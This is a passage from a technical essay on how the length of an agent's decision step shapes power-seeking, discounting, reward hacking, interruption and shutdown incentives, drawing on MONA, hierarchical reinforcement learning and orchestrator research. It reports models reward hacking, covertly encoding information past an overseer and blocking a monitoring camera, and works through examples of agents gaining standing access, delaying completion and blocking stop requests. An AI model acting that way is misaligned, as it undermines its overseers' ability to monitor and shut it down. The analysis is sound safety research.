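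This helps us analyse power-seeking, although the paper doesn't discuss it. The same policies are optimal in both models for any reward function they share. Suppose we draw random reward functions for complete turns and give states in the middle of a turn a reward of zero. The share of reward functions that favour refusing shutdown is then the same in both models. This no longer holds if we also allow reward functions that exist only in the token-level model, such as those that reward half-written commands.

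An agent can learn different things at the two levels even when the objective is the same. *Multiscale Policy Optimization* gives an example with a four-token turn. The first token determines whether the reward is 0.55 or 0.45, and the other three don't affect it. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start of the turn, but halfway through it wrongly predicts 0.35 after the better token and 0.65 after the worse one.

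Turn-level training gives the better token a credit of +0.05, without using the predictions in the middle. Token-level training uses those predictions and, with one common setting, gives the better token a credit of about −0.048, so the agent learns to choose the worse one.

The paper also compares how much improvement turn-level and token-level training can guarantee. Training usually changes a model in small updates, using runs from an earlier version, and the guarantee weakens as the new version behaves less like the old one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let Δ be the limit on how much the model's behaviour can change in each turn. For a run of 100 turns with 500 tokens each, the worst-case penalty is 9,900Δ at the turn level and 59,800Δ at the token level. Actual training may do much better than either bound.

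The method, MPO, first estimates the credit for each turn, then adjusts the credit of individual tokens while keeping their average equal to the turn's credit. Like PPO, it corrects for the difference between the new model and the version that produced the data. MPO calculates this correction for each complete turn, though a variant calculates it for each token. The table gives success rates on three sets of search questions for a 4-billion-parameter model.

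| Training method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO by token | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| MPO with the same credit for every token in a turn | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| MPO with the correction made by token | 45.7% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Full MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Before this training, the model scored 8.8% on BrowseComp-Plus. Full MPO also beat GRPO and four other methods on all nine measures in the paper, for this model and for one with 30 billion parameters. Its lead ranged from about 0.1 to more than 5 percentage points. Each setting had only one training run, so the smallest differences could be noise.

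Most of the improvement over PPO on BrowseComp-Plus came from distinguishing between tokens within a turn. Some parts of a turn matter more than others, even if the environment responds only to complete turns, and an agent learns faster when training reflects this.

### What the critic shows about decisions

The researchers chose this design after looking at how a critic's predictions changed over a run. They analysed 2,048 runs, containing 16,323 turns, from eight stages of training one search agent. For each run, they split the variance of the predictions into variance between turns and variance within turns. Variance between turns made up a median of 89.5% of the total and was the larger part in 93.8% of runs.

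It is tempting to conclude that the agent's real decisions happen from turn to turn, but a high share would be likely even if turns had no special role. The runs had about eight turns on average. Suppose the prediction rose steadily over eight turns of equal length and took no notice of where they began or ended. Each turn would cover an eighth of the range, so only 1/64 of the variance would lie within turns and 98% would lie between them. If the prediction instead wandered at random, about 7/8 of the variance, or 87.5%, would lie between turns. (These comparisons are not in the paper.)

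A more direct test is whether predictions jump at the boundary between turns. The paper reports that boundaries account for only 9.2% of the squared changes from one token to the next. The average jump at a boundary was larger than the average spread of predictions within a turn in only 22.4% of runs. Still, an eight-turn run has only seven boundaries among what may be thousands of tokens, so predictions typically change much more at a boundary than at an ordinary token.

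A jump in the critic's prediction also doesn't have to reflect a decision. If a search returns the right document, the prediction should rise because the agent is now more likely to succeed, even if it settled on that search several turns earlier. An agent could also choose between two equally promising plans without any change in the prediction. The critic estimates expected reward under the agent's present behaviour and doesn't identify where the agent could have done something else.

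### Long runs without discounting

*Multiscale Policy Optimization* follows convention in setting γ to 1. Shen and colleagues explain that only tasks that might go on forever need a lower γ to keep total reward finite.

With γ = 1, a reward counts in full however late in a run it arrives, so the limits on the run determine how far ahead reward can matter. The search agents in *Multiscale Policy Optimization* had at most 20 turns and 32,768 tokens of response. For the automation tasks, the limits were 50 steps and 64,000 tokens.

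Whether a run is limited by turns or by tokens can therefore change what the agent should do. In the hypothetical coding run, a limit of 20 turns would end the job after the first subtask. A limit of 32,768 tokens, if it counted only the agent's own output, would allow 65 calls and end the job during testing. Using two calls to gain resources is worthwhile only if enough of the run remains to use those resources. Unlike a token limit, a turn limit also gives the agent a reason to put more commands into each call.

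Training methods often use another number that looks like a discount rate. To estimate an advantage, PPO calculates how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted at each step:

δ = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

It then adds up these surprises, weighting the surprise l steps later by (γλ)^l. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next step's surprise. At λ = 1, it uses everything in the rest of the run, which avoids the critic's errors but makes the estimate noisier.

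The discount rate γ changes the agent's goal, while λ changes how the agent estimates progress towards it. If the critic is accurate, its later prediction errors average zero, so λ does not change the expected estimate. An agent trained with γ = 1 and λ = 0.8 is therefore not short-sighted in the sense of the power-seeking theorems. However, a low λ can still prevent the agent from learning about distant consequences if the critic is inaccurate.

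The right value of λ, like the right discount rate, depends on the length of a step. *Multiscale Policy Optimization* uses 0.8 per turn and 0.95 per token, which correspond to ranges of roughly 5 turns and 20 tokens. Li and colleagues found that γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well for turns, but that token-level PPO needed both to be exactly 1. At λ = 0.95 per token, a prediction error 500 tokens later has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹², so the training signal for early tokens in a long run contains almost no information about how the run ended.

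### Training that ignores later steps

Some researchers want the agent to be short-sighted. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of whether the action seems a good idea for the long term, but not on rewards from later steps. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, this amounts to setting γ_a to 0.

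MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in an unintended way by preparing for it several steps earlier. Ordinary training reinforces all the steps that led to a successful hack, including those whose purpose no human recognised. Under MONA, a preparatory step gets no credit for the later reward, so the agent learns it only if it brings immediate reward or the overseer approves of it.

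Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, earning reward when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy. In the second, the model reviewed loan applications, and ordinary training led it to pass on information about applicants in a coded form that an overseer would miss. In the third, an agent in a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes. Agents trained with MONA avoided the unintended strategy in all three environments.

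This protection only works between steps. Suppose a program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and easy tests every time. If writing the tests is a separate step, the agent favors thorough tests as long as the overseer rates them even slightly higher than easy ones. If writing the tests and the program is a single step, the agent's score is the overseer's rating plus a reward of 1 for passing. Easy tests then earn 0.4 more reward on average, so the agent favors thorough tests only if the overseer rates them more than 0.4 higher.

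The same applies to the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after two calls spent gaining access to a faster server. If each call is a step, the agent gets no credit under MONA for the later 3, so it will start by seeking access only if the overseer rates that more than 1 higher than taking the immediate reward. If a subtask of 20 calls is one step, the reward of 3 falls within the same step, and the agent should seek access unless the overseer objects strongly enough.

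| Decision step in the coding run | Ratings the overseer must give | Longest plan that the step's own reward can reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 50,000 | 1 token |
| Turn | 100 | 1 call |
| Subtask | 5 | 20 calls |
| Plan | 1 | the whole job |

If the whole plan is one step, MONA gives no protection against multi-step hacking beyond what the overseer can notice in the complete plan. If a step is very short, such as one token of an unfinished command, the overseer can't easily tell whether it is a good idea. Short steps also limit what the agent can learn, since it gets credit for a long-term strategy only if the overseer can see the strategy's value in advance.

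Measures of power also depend on the length of a step. In the earlier example of the lobby and the branching corridor, the lobby has more POWER when γ is close to 0 and each step is a turn. If all five turns count as one step and only the places where that step can end carry reward, the corridor has more POWER at the same γ. An agent that cares only about its next step can therefore prefer the position with more long-term possibilities if that step is long enough.

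MONA also requires the overseer's rating to be a forecast. If overseers rate a run's early steps after seeing how it turned out, they bring back the incentive the method was meant to remove. And an overseer who thinks more access would be useful may approve of an agent's request for it, and MONA will then reinforce asking for access.

Treating each turn as a step doesn't guarantee that the steps are short. In one tool call, a language-model agent can submit a script that creates an account, copies a password and schedules a task for the following week. If the environment runs the script and returns a reward, MONA treats the whole script as a single action.

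## Subtasks, subgoals and interruption

A script that runs many commands in one tool call is an option, so one choice by the agent leads to many smaller, lower-level steps.

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent has several levels of control, each of which can have its own reward, horizon (how far ahead its reward extends) and rule for when its work is finished. The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume a single reward function, so they can lead to different conclusions about different levels of the same system.

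### Managers, workers and subtasks

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* describes a hierarchy in which managers set tasks for sub-managers and control their rewards. Their example is a maze divided into quarters, each divided into quarters again. A middle manager can order a move to a neighbouring region or a search for the goal within the current one. Only the lowest level moves the agent. A manager regains control when the agent enters a new region at that manager's level, so one decision step for a manager can last many steps for the level below.

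Dayan and Hinton use two main principles. Under *reward hiding*, a sub-manager earns reward for carrying out its order even if the order was a mistake, and earns nothing for achieving the manager's goal in some other way. Under *information hiding*, a sub-manager doesn't know what its manager has been told to do, and the manager's superior doesn't know how the manager does it.

In a 32-by-32 maze, this system was slower at first than ordinary single-level learning because it wasted many actions on orders it could not yet carry out. Later it learned much faster. It also learned to make moves that its current goal did not require, which helped it explore after the researchers moved the goal.

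Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines a subtask by three components: a rule for which states end it, a set of actions (which may include other subtasks), and a *pseudo-reward* for each state in which it can end. The pseudo-reward indicates to the learner how desirable each ending is but does not count towards the reward for the whole job.

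In Dietterich's main example, a taxi's job consists of two subtasks, getting a passenger and delivering them. Every action gives a reward of −1, and a successful delivery gives a reward of 20. Both subtasks use a third subtask for driving to a given place. The driving subtask allows only the four directions of movement, so the taxi can't pick anyone up while this subtask is running.

Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, and delivery will take eight actions after the pickup. Driving to the passenger is worth −1. Getting the passenger is worth −2, because it also includes the pickup. The whole job is worth 10, which is −2 plus 12 for the delivery. At the same moment, then, the taxi has a one-step problem worth −1 at the lowest level and a ten-step problem worth 10 at the top level.

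### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

An agent can do each subtask as well as possible and still do the whole job badly, so Dietterich distinguishes two standards. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

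The difference appears in a simple maze. A robot in the left-hand room has to reach a goal in the right-hand room, and every move has a reward of -1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door. The subtask for the left-hand room ends when the robot leaves, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at either door. Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. A recursively optimal robot uses the lower door and takes eight moves in total. A hierarchically optimal robot uses the upper door and takes six.

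The two standards agree if each door's pseudo-reward equals its value for the rest of the job, which is −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, but the designer would have to know these values in advance. In practice, Dietterich gives every successful ending a pseudo-reward of 0 and every other ending a fixed penalty, such as −100. Sutton and colleagues train their hallway options with similar values, 1 for reaching the intended hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. A controller trained on such values gets no reward for leaving things in a better state for the next subtask.

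### Standing access in the coding run

This short-sightedness can determine whether an agent acquires resources. Suppose the coding agent can spend two calls gaining standing access to a server, such as a permanent login. It then saves one call in every subtask, including the current one, because it no longer has to request permission. Each call costs 1, there is no discounting, and the result of the job is the same either way. (This example is invented.)

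If a controller's reward covers only the first subtask, it doesn't seek access, because the subtask takes 20 calls without access and 21 with it (two to gain access and 19 for the work). If a planner's reward covers all five subtasks, it does seek access, because the total falls from 100 calls to 97. But the planner can do this only if gaining access is one of the moves it can choose, which it isn't if the planner can choose only among the five original subtasks.

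| Level that can gain access | Calls that count in its reward | Decision | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | all five subtasks | accepts | 97 calls |
| Controller | its own subtask | declines | 100 calls |
| Controller | all five subtasks | accepts | 97 calls |
| Neither | any | has no such move | 100 calls |

If each level has its own reward, acquiring a resource that is useful only later requires a single level to have both a long enough horizon and the option to acquire it. In the second row, the controller can gain access, but only the planner has a long enough horizon. The result is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy allows a better policy that gains access during the first subtask and finishes in 97 calls.

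"Long enough" here means more than two remaining subtasks. At the start of the fourth subtask, gaining access takes as many calls as it saves, and at the start of the fifth it takes one more call than it saves.

A designer could recover the three lost calls by correcting the controller's pseudo-reward. Finishing the first subtask with access saves four calls later, so the pseudo-reward for that ending should be 4 higher. The controller then loses 1 during the subtask and gains 4 at the end, so it accepts. This correction also gives the controller the same reason to acquire resources that the planner has.

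Some methods for training language-model agents already reward the lower level for long-term results. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that, on every turn, writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. In the paper's derivation, the credit for each action depends on all the reward until the end of the run, including reward from later subgoals. This corresponds to the third row of the table. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 83.3% in the WebShop environment, which were 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

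### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Many current systems divide the levels between different agents. An *orchestrator* plans the work and delegates parts of it to sub-agents. In *SwarmBench*'s (2026) definition, the orchestrator creates sub-agents during the run and specifies each one's role, underlying model, tools and instructions. The list of tools largely determines the sub-agent's menu. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which a sub-agent for exploring code has only tools that read files, whereas early versions gave sub-agents all the main agent's tools. Each sub-agent also has a limited number of iterations.

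*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats options as only an analogy for this kind of delegation. Research on options usually assumes a list fixed in advance, but an orchestrator writes instructions in ordinary language, and its sub-agents call tools and return summaries.

In the standing-access example, then, leaving a move off a list of subtasks may not remove it from the planner's menu. An orchestrator that writes its own instructions can ask a sub-agent to get a permanent login. The request will fail if every sub-agent can only read files, but it may succeed if one of them can run any command. The orchestrator's menu therefore depends on what its sub-agents can do as well as on its own tools. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for answering research questions, the orchestrator's own tools are mainly for creating and monitoring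 tasks, exchanging messages and preparing a report, so most of what it can do depends on its sub-agents.

### Resources gained inside a subtask

A planner's model can also miss resources that a controller has acquired. Suppose standing access saves three calls in the first subtask alone, so that the controller finishes in 19 calls with access instead of 20 without it. The controller then gains access just to finish the subtask sooner. If the planner's model records only which subtasks are complete, it shows one ordinary step that took 19 calls.

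The agent can now do more, but the planner's model has no separate state for an agent with access. Suppose that after the first subtask, an agent without access could settle permanently in either of two finished states, while an agent with access could settle in any of five. If rewards are uniformly distributed and each finished state is one step away, POWER is 2/3 without access and 5/6 with it. Both situations must have the same POWER in the planner's model because it represents them as the same state.

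Leaving details out of a level's state is often harmless. While the taxi is fetching a passenger, for instance, the passenger's destination doesn't matter. Leaving out standing access can cause problems because that access changes what the agent can do later. Dayan and Hinton warn that in their own system, if the agent's future depends on details a higher level can't observe, that level's problem no longer has the Markov property and may be impossible to solve.

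A resource can also outlast the subtask in which an agent acquired it. In *ArcticSwarm*, a sub-agent that completes a task returns to a pool, keeps the record of its work, and later reviews other work. The system can give the sub-agent a new role and new tools, but a password it read earlier could still be in its record.

One solution is to evaluate an option by everything that happens while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) defines an option's safety as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. If each of 20 calls is safe with probability 0.99, the whole subtask is safe with probability 0.82. The method estimates each option's safety from experience and makes the agent less likely to choose unsafe options.

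They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. Each option took the vehicle to the next intersection. On the larger map, the method reduced safety violations by 87% compared with the same learning algorithm without this protection, even though it was still learning which options were safe. When it used safety estimates learned beforehand, the vehicle committed almost no violations.

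The method depends on a safety rule for individual steps. If the rule rates a call that gains a permanent login as completely safe, that call multiplies the product by 1, and the subtask looks as safe as it would without the login.

### When a controller delays finishing

When a subtask ends, its controller stops acting and collects no more reward from it, so the ending is a local form of shutdown. Whether the controller has a reason to delay the ending depends on how much of its reward comes from working on the subtask and how much comes from finishing it.

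Suppose finishing earns a single reward of g, and each extra step of work earns c. Finishing now is worth g, while working for one more step and then finishing is worth c + γg. The controller should delay if

c > (1 − γ)g

In the taxi example, c is −1, so the taxi should finish as soon as possible. But suppose a sub-agent earns 1 for finishing a code review and 0.05 for each extra call it spends checking files. With γ = 0.99 per call, 0.05 is above the threshold of 0.01, so the sub-agent should keep checking files until it reaches its limit. With γ = 1, any positive reward for extra work has the same effect.

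Changing the step from a call to a token without converting γ can reverse this result. If each call takes 500 tokens, a reward of 0.05 per call is 0.0001 per token. With γ = 0.99 per token, the threshold is 0.01 per token, so the sub-agent should finish at once. Converting γ to about 0.99998 per token lowers the threshold to about 0.00002, so the sub-agent should again delay.

A badly designed stopping rule can also prevent the whole job from ending. Dietterich lets the robot in the two-room maze move west, and ends the right-hand room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot finishes the subtask soonest by going back to the left-hand room. The subtask there sends it to the right again, and the cycle repeats forever.

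Some researchers try to remove the incentive to extend a run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. In Thorstad's example, an agent in a grid can press a button to extend the run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent often learns to press it to collect more coins. An agent trained this way instead chooses randomly between the two lengths and collects as many coins as it can in the time available. Thorstad objects that such an agent can miss out on many coins, because it is no more likely to choose the longer run when that run offers far more of them.

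The training condition also depends on the decision step, although Thorstad doesn't discuss this. Two runs of 100 calls have the same length if each call is a step, but usually different lengths if each token is a step. If each subtask is one step, a sub-agent can add 50 calls to its code review without adding a step to the run. The condition then does nothing to stop the sub-agent from delaying the end of the subtask.

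### The interruption theorem

So far, each subtask has continued until its stopping rule ended it. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse, and usually does better, if it abandons a subtask when a better choice appears.

Suppose an agent chooses its options by a policy μ that depends only on the current state. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing option o from state s until it ends and then following μ, and let V(s) be the value of choosing a new option by μ immediately. Let the agent stop an option early in any state where Q(s, o) is less than V(s). By the theorem, the new behaviour is at least as good as the old from every starting state, and strictly better from any state where the agent has some chance of stopping an option early.

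This is true for any MDP and any set of options. If an option has memory, the agent has to compare values using everything that has happened since the option began, not just the current state.

The proof starts with an agent that can interrupt only its first option and must finish all the later ones. Until it interrupts, it behaves as it would without that ability. It then exchanges a continuation worth Q(s, o) for a new choice worth V(s), which is higher, so being able to interrupt the first option can't reduce the total value. The same argument applies to the second option, then the third, and so on, until all the options are interruptible.

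Sutton and colleagues give the example of an agent that travels between landmarks on its way to a goal. Each option takes it directly to one landmark. If it has to reach each landmark before choosing the next, the best route takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt one option to start another, it turns toward the next landmark early and takes 474 steps. The shortest route using base actions takes 425.

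In another example, the agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. The first option brings the mass to rest at position 1. The second can start anywhere beyond 0.5 and brings the mass to rest at position 2. The agent needs more than 200 steps if it has to finish the first option, because the mass must almost stop halfway. It needs 121 if it can switch to the second while the mass is still moving.

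The theorem gives an agent a better way to use its existing policy, but it doesn't show that this policy is the best one for an agent that can interrupt. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) distinguishes improving the use of a policy from finding the best one, using a small grid in which each step carries a penalty of 1.

| Policy | Return if the agent finishes each subtask | Return if it reconsiders at every step |
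|---|---|---|
| Optimised for finishing each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Optimised for reconsidering at every step | −14 | −8 |

Reconsidering saves one step without any change to the policy, and optimising the policy for reconsidering saves three more. The optimised policy does worse than the original if the agent has to finish every subtask, because it relies on being able to change course.

Liu and Jing also identify when reconsidering at every step is at least as good as following the existing rule for when a level may choose again. If the level's policy for choosing subtasks is optimal under that rule, this holds when the hierarchy has only two levels, or when the higher level can directly choose everything that the levels below it can. In other hierarchies, reconsidering at every step can make things worse because the lower levels may be pursuing different rewards.

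Their experiments also show a benefit of committing to options during training. In a version of the four rooms with eight options and frequent random slips, trained agents took an average of 28.9 steps when they finished each option and 23.4 when they reconsidered at every step. Agents trained for reconsideration took an average of 16.8, but they still finished each option while gathering experience. Agents that reconsidered at every step from the beginning of training did worse, because following an option for longer helps an agent explore.

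### How quickly an agent can respond to a stop request

Suppose a person asks the coding agent to stop while it is working on a subtask of 20 calls. If the agent has to finish the subtask before responding, it makes between 0 and 19 more calls after the current one, or 9.5 on average if the request is equally likely to arrive during any call. An agent that reconsiders after every call can respond as soon as the current call ends.

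The average delay is longer if subtasks vary in length. Suppose half of them take 1 call and half take 99, for an average of 50. A request is 99 times as likely to arrive during a long subtask as during a short one, so the average delay is about 48.5 calls. If every subtask took exactly 50 calls, the average delay would be 24.5 calls.

An agent that responds faster to a request isn't necessarily more obedient, because the interruption theorem guarantees an improvement only according to the agent's own reward. Suppose continuing the subtask is worth 5 to the agent and complying with the request is worth 6. An agent that reconsiders after every call complies at once, while one that has to finish the subtask complies about 10 calls later. If complying is worth only 3 and the agent can also block the request, which is worth 7, the first agent blocks it at once and the second does so about 10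 calls later. The delay gives people time to stop the second agent by other means, although that agent may do harm in the meantime.

A designer could instead make every subtask end when a stop request arrives, whatever the agent's values. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the rule can end a subtask that the agent would do better to continue. The rule alone also doesn't guarantee that the agent shuts down, since ending a subtask returns control to the planner, which might start the same subtask again.

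Current systems differ in how often they can change course. Peng and colleagues' agent can switch its subgoal on every turn. In *ArcticSwarm*, a sub-agent can take up to 200 turns and the orchestrator up to 1,200. If a stop request reached only the orchestrator, and the orchestrator had to wait for a sub-agent to finish, the delay could be nearly 200 turns. It may be shorter, because the orchestrator's wait expires after 300 seconds by default.

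An agent that reconsiders after every call can't respond to a stop request during a call that runs a long script until the script finishes, unless the script checks for requests or somebody stops it from outside. A script that schedules a task for the following week may finish within seconds. The agent could then accept shutdown immediately, but the task would still run.

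## Whole plans chosen at once

An agent that submits a long script makes many of its later decisions in advance. At the extreme, it chooses its entire plan at the start, in a single decision step.

How much this changes depends on whether the plan is open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a closed-loop plan includes conditional instructions, such as "run the tests, release the fix if they pass, and revise it if they fail". *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy in the closed-loop sense, as a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations.

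There are usually far more closed-loop plans than open-loop ones. Suppose an agent acts three times, chooses between two actions each time, and sees one of two results after each action. It has 2³ = 8 open-loop plans. A closed-loop plan specifies a first action, a second action for each result of the first, and a third action for each of the four possible pairs of results from the first two. That makes seven choices and 2⁷ = 128 plans, including the eight that ignore the results.

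### When choosing a plan is the same as choosing each step

With exponential discounting, an agent that picks the best closed-loop plan at the start behaves like one that chooses well at every step. To see why, compare two plans that differ only in what the agent does after reaching some situation at step t. At the start, the difference in their values is

probability of reaching the situation × γ^t × difference in value from there on

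The probability of reaching a situation and the discount γ^t are both positive, so whichever continuation ranks higher at the start also ranks higher when the agent reaches that situation. The best plan therefore already contains the best continuation from every situation the agent might reach, and being able to interrupt it adds no value.

The power-seeking theorems can still hold even for the longest decision step, where the agent chooses a whole plan at the start, if the plan is closed-loop and the model keeps the base states, their rewards and the discounting per base step. Such a plan can include a change of course if a test fails at the 37th tool call, but not a response to something it doesn't provide for.

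### Counting and flexibility

An agent has two separate reasons to keep outcomes available. First, if more end states lie in one direction, more goals are best served by going that way. Second, the agent may later learn something that affects which outcome it should pursue.

The counting reason still applies when the agent chooses a whole plan at once. In the earlier example, three end states could be reached through state x and two through state y. An agent choosing among the five complete plans still goes through x for 3/5 of reward functions, because three of the five plans do. With no chance events, it doesn't matter whether those plans are open-loop or closed-loop.

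Flexibility is different. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind whichever of two doors opens, and a coin toss decides which one after the agent has chosen its route. Route H leads to a hall where the agent can see which door has opened and walk through it. Route L leads to one door only, but pays a bonus of 0.2. (This example and the next are invented.)

| Planner | Value of route H | Value of route L | Choice |
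|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop | 1 | 0.7 | H |
| Open-loop | 0.5 | 0.7 | L |

The open-loop planner must choose a door before the toss, so it gains nothing from being able to reach both, and any bonus is enough to make it choose L. The closed-loop planner would need a bonus of more than 0.5 to choose L. That threshold is the same whether it chooses in one step or two, because "take H, then use whichever door opens" is a single plan worth 1.

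Most situations involve both reasons. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or carry on. If it carries on, a coin lands heads or tails and the agent presses one of two buttons. Each combination of coin and button leads to a different end state. Only the end states have rewards, which are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What the agent can do if it carries on | Share of reward functions for which carrying on is better |
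|---|---|
| Press the only button there is | 1/2 |
| Press a button chosen before the toss | 37/60, or about 62% |
| Press a button chosen after the toss | 2/3, or about 67% |

Having two plans instead of one raises the share from 50% to 62%, and being able to respond to the coin adds the last five points. Replacing the coin with 100 equally likely results, each with its own two end states, leaves the closed-loop share at 2/3 but lowers the open-loop share to about 52%. In a very unpredictable environment, an open-loop planner has little reason to avoid shutdown, because each of its plans leads to an average of many random rewards.

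Tarsney's general argument about information shows the same difference. He describes what an agent can do as a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Free information never removes a lottery from the set, because the agent can always ignore it. It may add lotteries, because the agent can also act differently depending on what it learns. An open-loop planner can only ignore what it learns, so information adds no lotteries to its set. The argument that most agents will seek information therefore doesn't apply to open-loop planners.

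### Discounting that makes an agent change its plan

Choosing a whole plan at the start and choosing at each step can lead to different actions if the agent doesn't discount exponentially. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, a common model of human impatience, a reward's present value is its size divided by (1 + delay). Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 at step 10 or a reward of 15 at step 12. At the start, these are worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and 15/13, or about 1.15, so the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. If it chooses again at step 10, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger is worth 15/3 = 5, so it takes the smaller one.

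The agent values the two rewards equally at step 7 and prefers the smaller one after that. An exponential discounter never switches its preference. At γ = 0.9, it values the later reward 21.5% more than the earlier one, however far away they both are.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions a human example of this reversal. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. The paper proves that an agent will stick to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it gives to future rewards at any later time are its original weights multiplied by a constant. If the weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting meets this condition, as the economist Strotz had already shown for continuous time. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date,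 and none after it, also sticks to its plans.

The length of the decision step directly affects the hyperbolic agent's behaviour if the agent has to carry out whatever it has chosen until its next decision.

| Base steps between decisions | Decisions up to step 10 | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at every step | 10 |
| 6 | at 0 and 6 | 15 |
| 8 | at 0 and 8 | 10 |
| 12 | at 0 | 15 |

The result doesn't change steadily in one direction as steps get longer. The agent gets the 15 only if it makes no decision between step 7 and step 10.

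Lattimore and Hutter give a more extreme example, an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. At each step it can collect a reward or move on, and the reward grows a little with each move. At the start, it plans to move once and then collect a reward of 2/3. At the second step, it sees a slightly larger reward one step further, so it moves again. It does this forever and collects nothing. If its first two steps were a single decision, it would collect the 2/3. An exponential discounter in the same environment waits a while and then collects.

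Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter say these programs seldom have serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes three kinds of agent, which differ in how they deal with a plan they will later want to abandon. A *naive* agent works out the best plan again at every moment, so it plans on the 15 but takes the 10. A *pre-committed* agent forces its future self to follow the original plan, so it gets the 15. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want later and looks for a plan that it will not want to abandon. In this example, it expects from the beginning to take the 10.

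Decision theorists draw a similar distinction. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes *sophisticated* choice as the orthodox view. A sophisticated agent predicts its last decision, then works backwards to the first. The less orthodox view is *resolute* choice, in which the agent picks the best contingency plan and sticks to it, even if doing so later stops being best. A resolute agent behaves just like an agent that can bind itself in advance.

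At the start, getting the 15 is worth about 0.24 more to the sophisticated hyperbolic agent than getting the 10, so it would give up an immediate reward of up to that amount to make the 10 unavailable. It would be sacrificing reward to have fewer available outcomes, which is the opposite of what the power-seeking theorems lead us to expect. An exponential discounter in an MDP never has this reason to give up outcomes, because it never expects its future self to choose badly.

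Plan choice and step choice can also differ without discounting. In a puzzle from Gallow, an agent wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later pay 1 back. Before that payment, the agent can spend 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. The agent judges each act by how glad it would be to learn that it had performed that act. Once it knows the prediction, paying 1 is just a loss, so it won't pay, and the predictor will have foreseen this.

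The sophisticated agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, then gives up the 1, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent gives up only the 1, as planned, and ends up with 99. An ordinary MDP excludes such cases because nothing in it depends on a prediction of the agent's plan.

### Counting plans and later choices

Gallow uses this distinction to test whether agents with random desires would seek power. Each way the world could turn out gets an independent random value, with the same average and a symmetric spread. For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. If the agent is resolute, the same is true of any two complete plans.

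Choosing whole plans at once does not remove every tendency. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are five prizes. If all of them have the same distribution of values, "take the first" and "wait and take the second" are equally likely to be preferred to each other. But four of the five plans begin by waiting, so waiting on the first day is best for 4/5 of possible desires. Comparing plans two at a time does not reveal this tendency, because it is toward a group of plans with the same first step.

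A sophisticated agent also waits in 4/5 of cases, because it takes the first prize only if that prize beats all the others. Gallow warns that the size of the effect may differ between the two kinds of agent. The effect is the same size for both here, because the agent's desires don't change and nobody predicts its plan.

Gallow concludes that random desires favour acts that allow more choices later, but denies that this amounts to self-preservation. For example, suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of its plans begin with roulette, even though roulette could kill it.

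The number of later choices depends on how the modeller divides up time. Suppose we divide the first day of the prize game into 500 steps and let the agent take the first prize at any of them. If we define an outcome only by which prize the agent gets, the first prize is still best for 1/5 of desires. If we also include the step at which the agent takes it, 500 of the 504 outcomes involve the first prize, so it is best for more than 99% of desires. Like paraphrases of a tool call, the extra outcomes change the count without adding a new prize.

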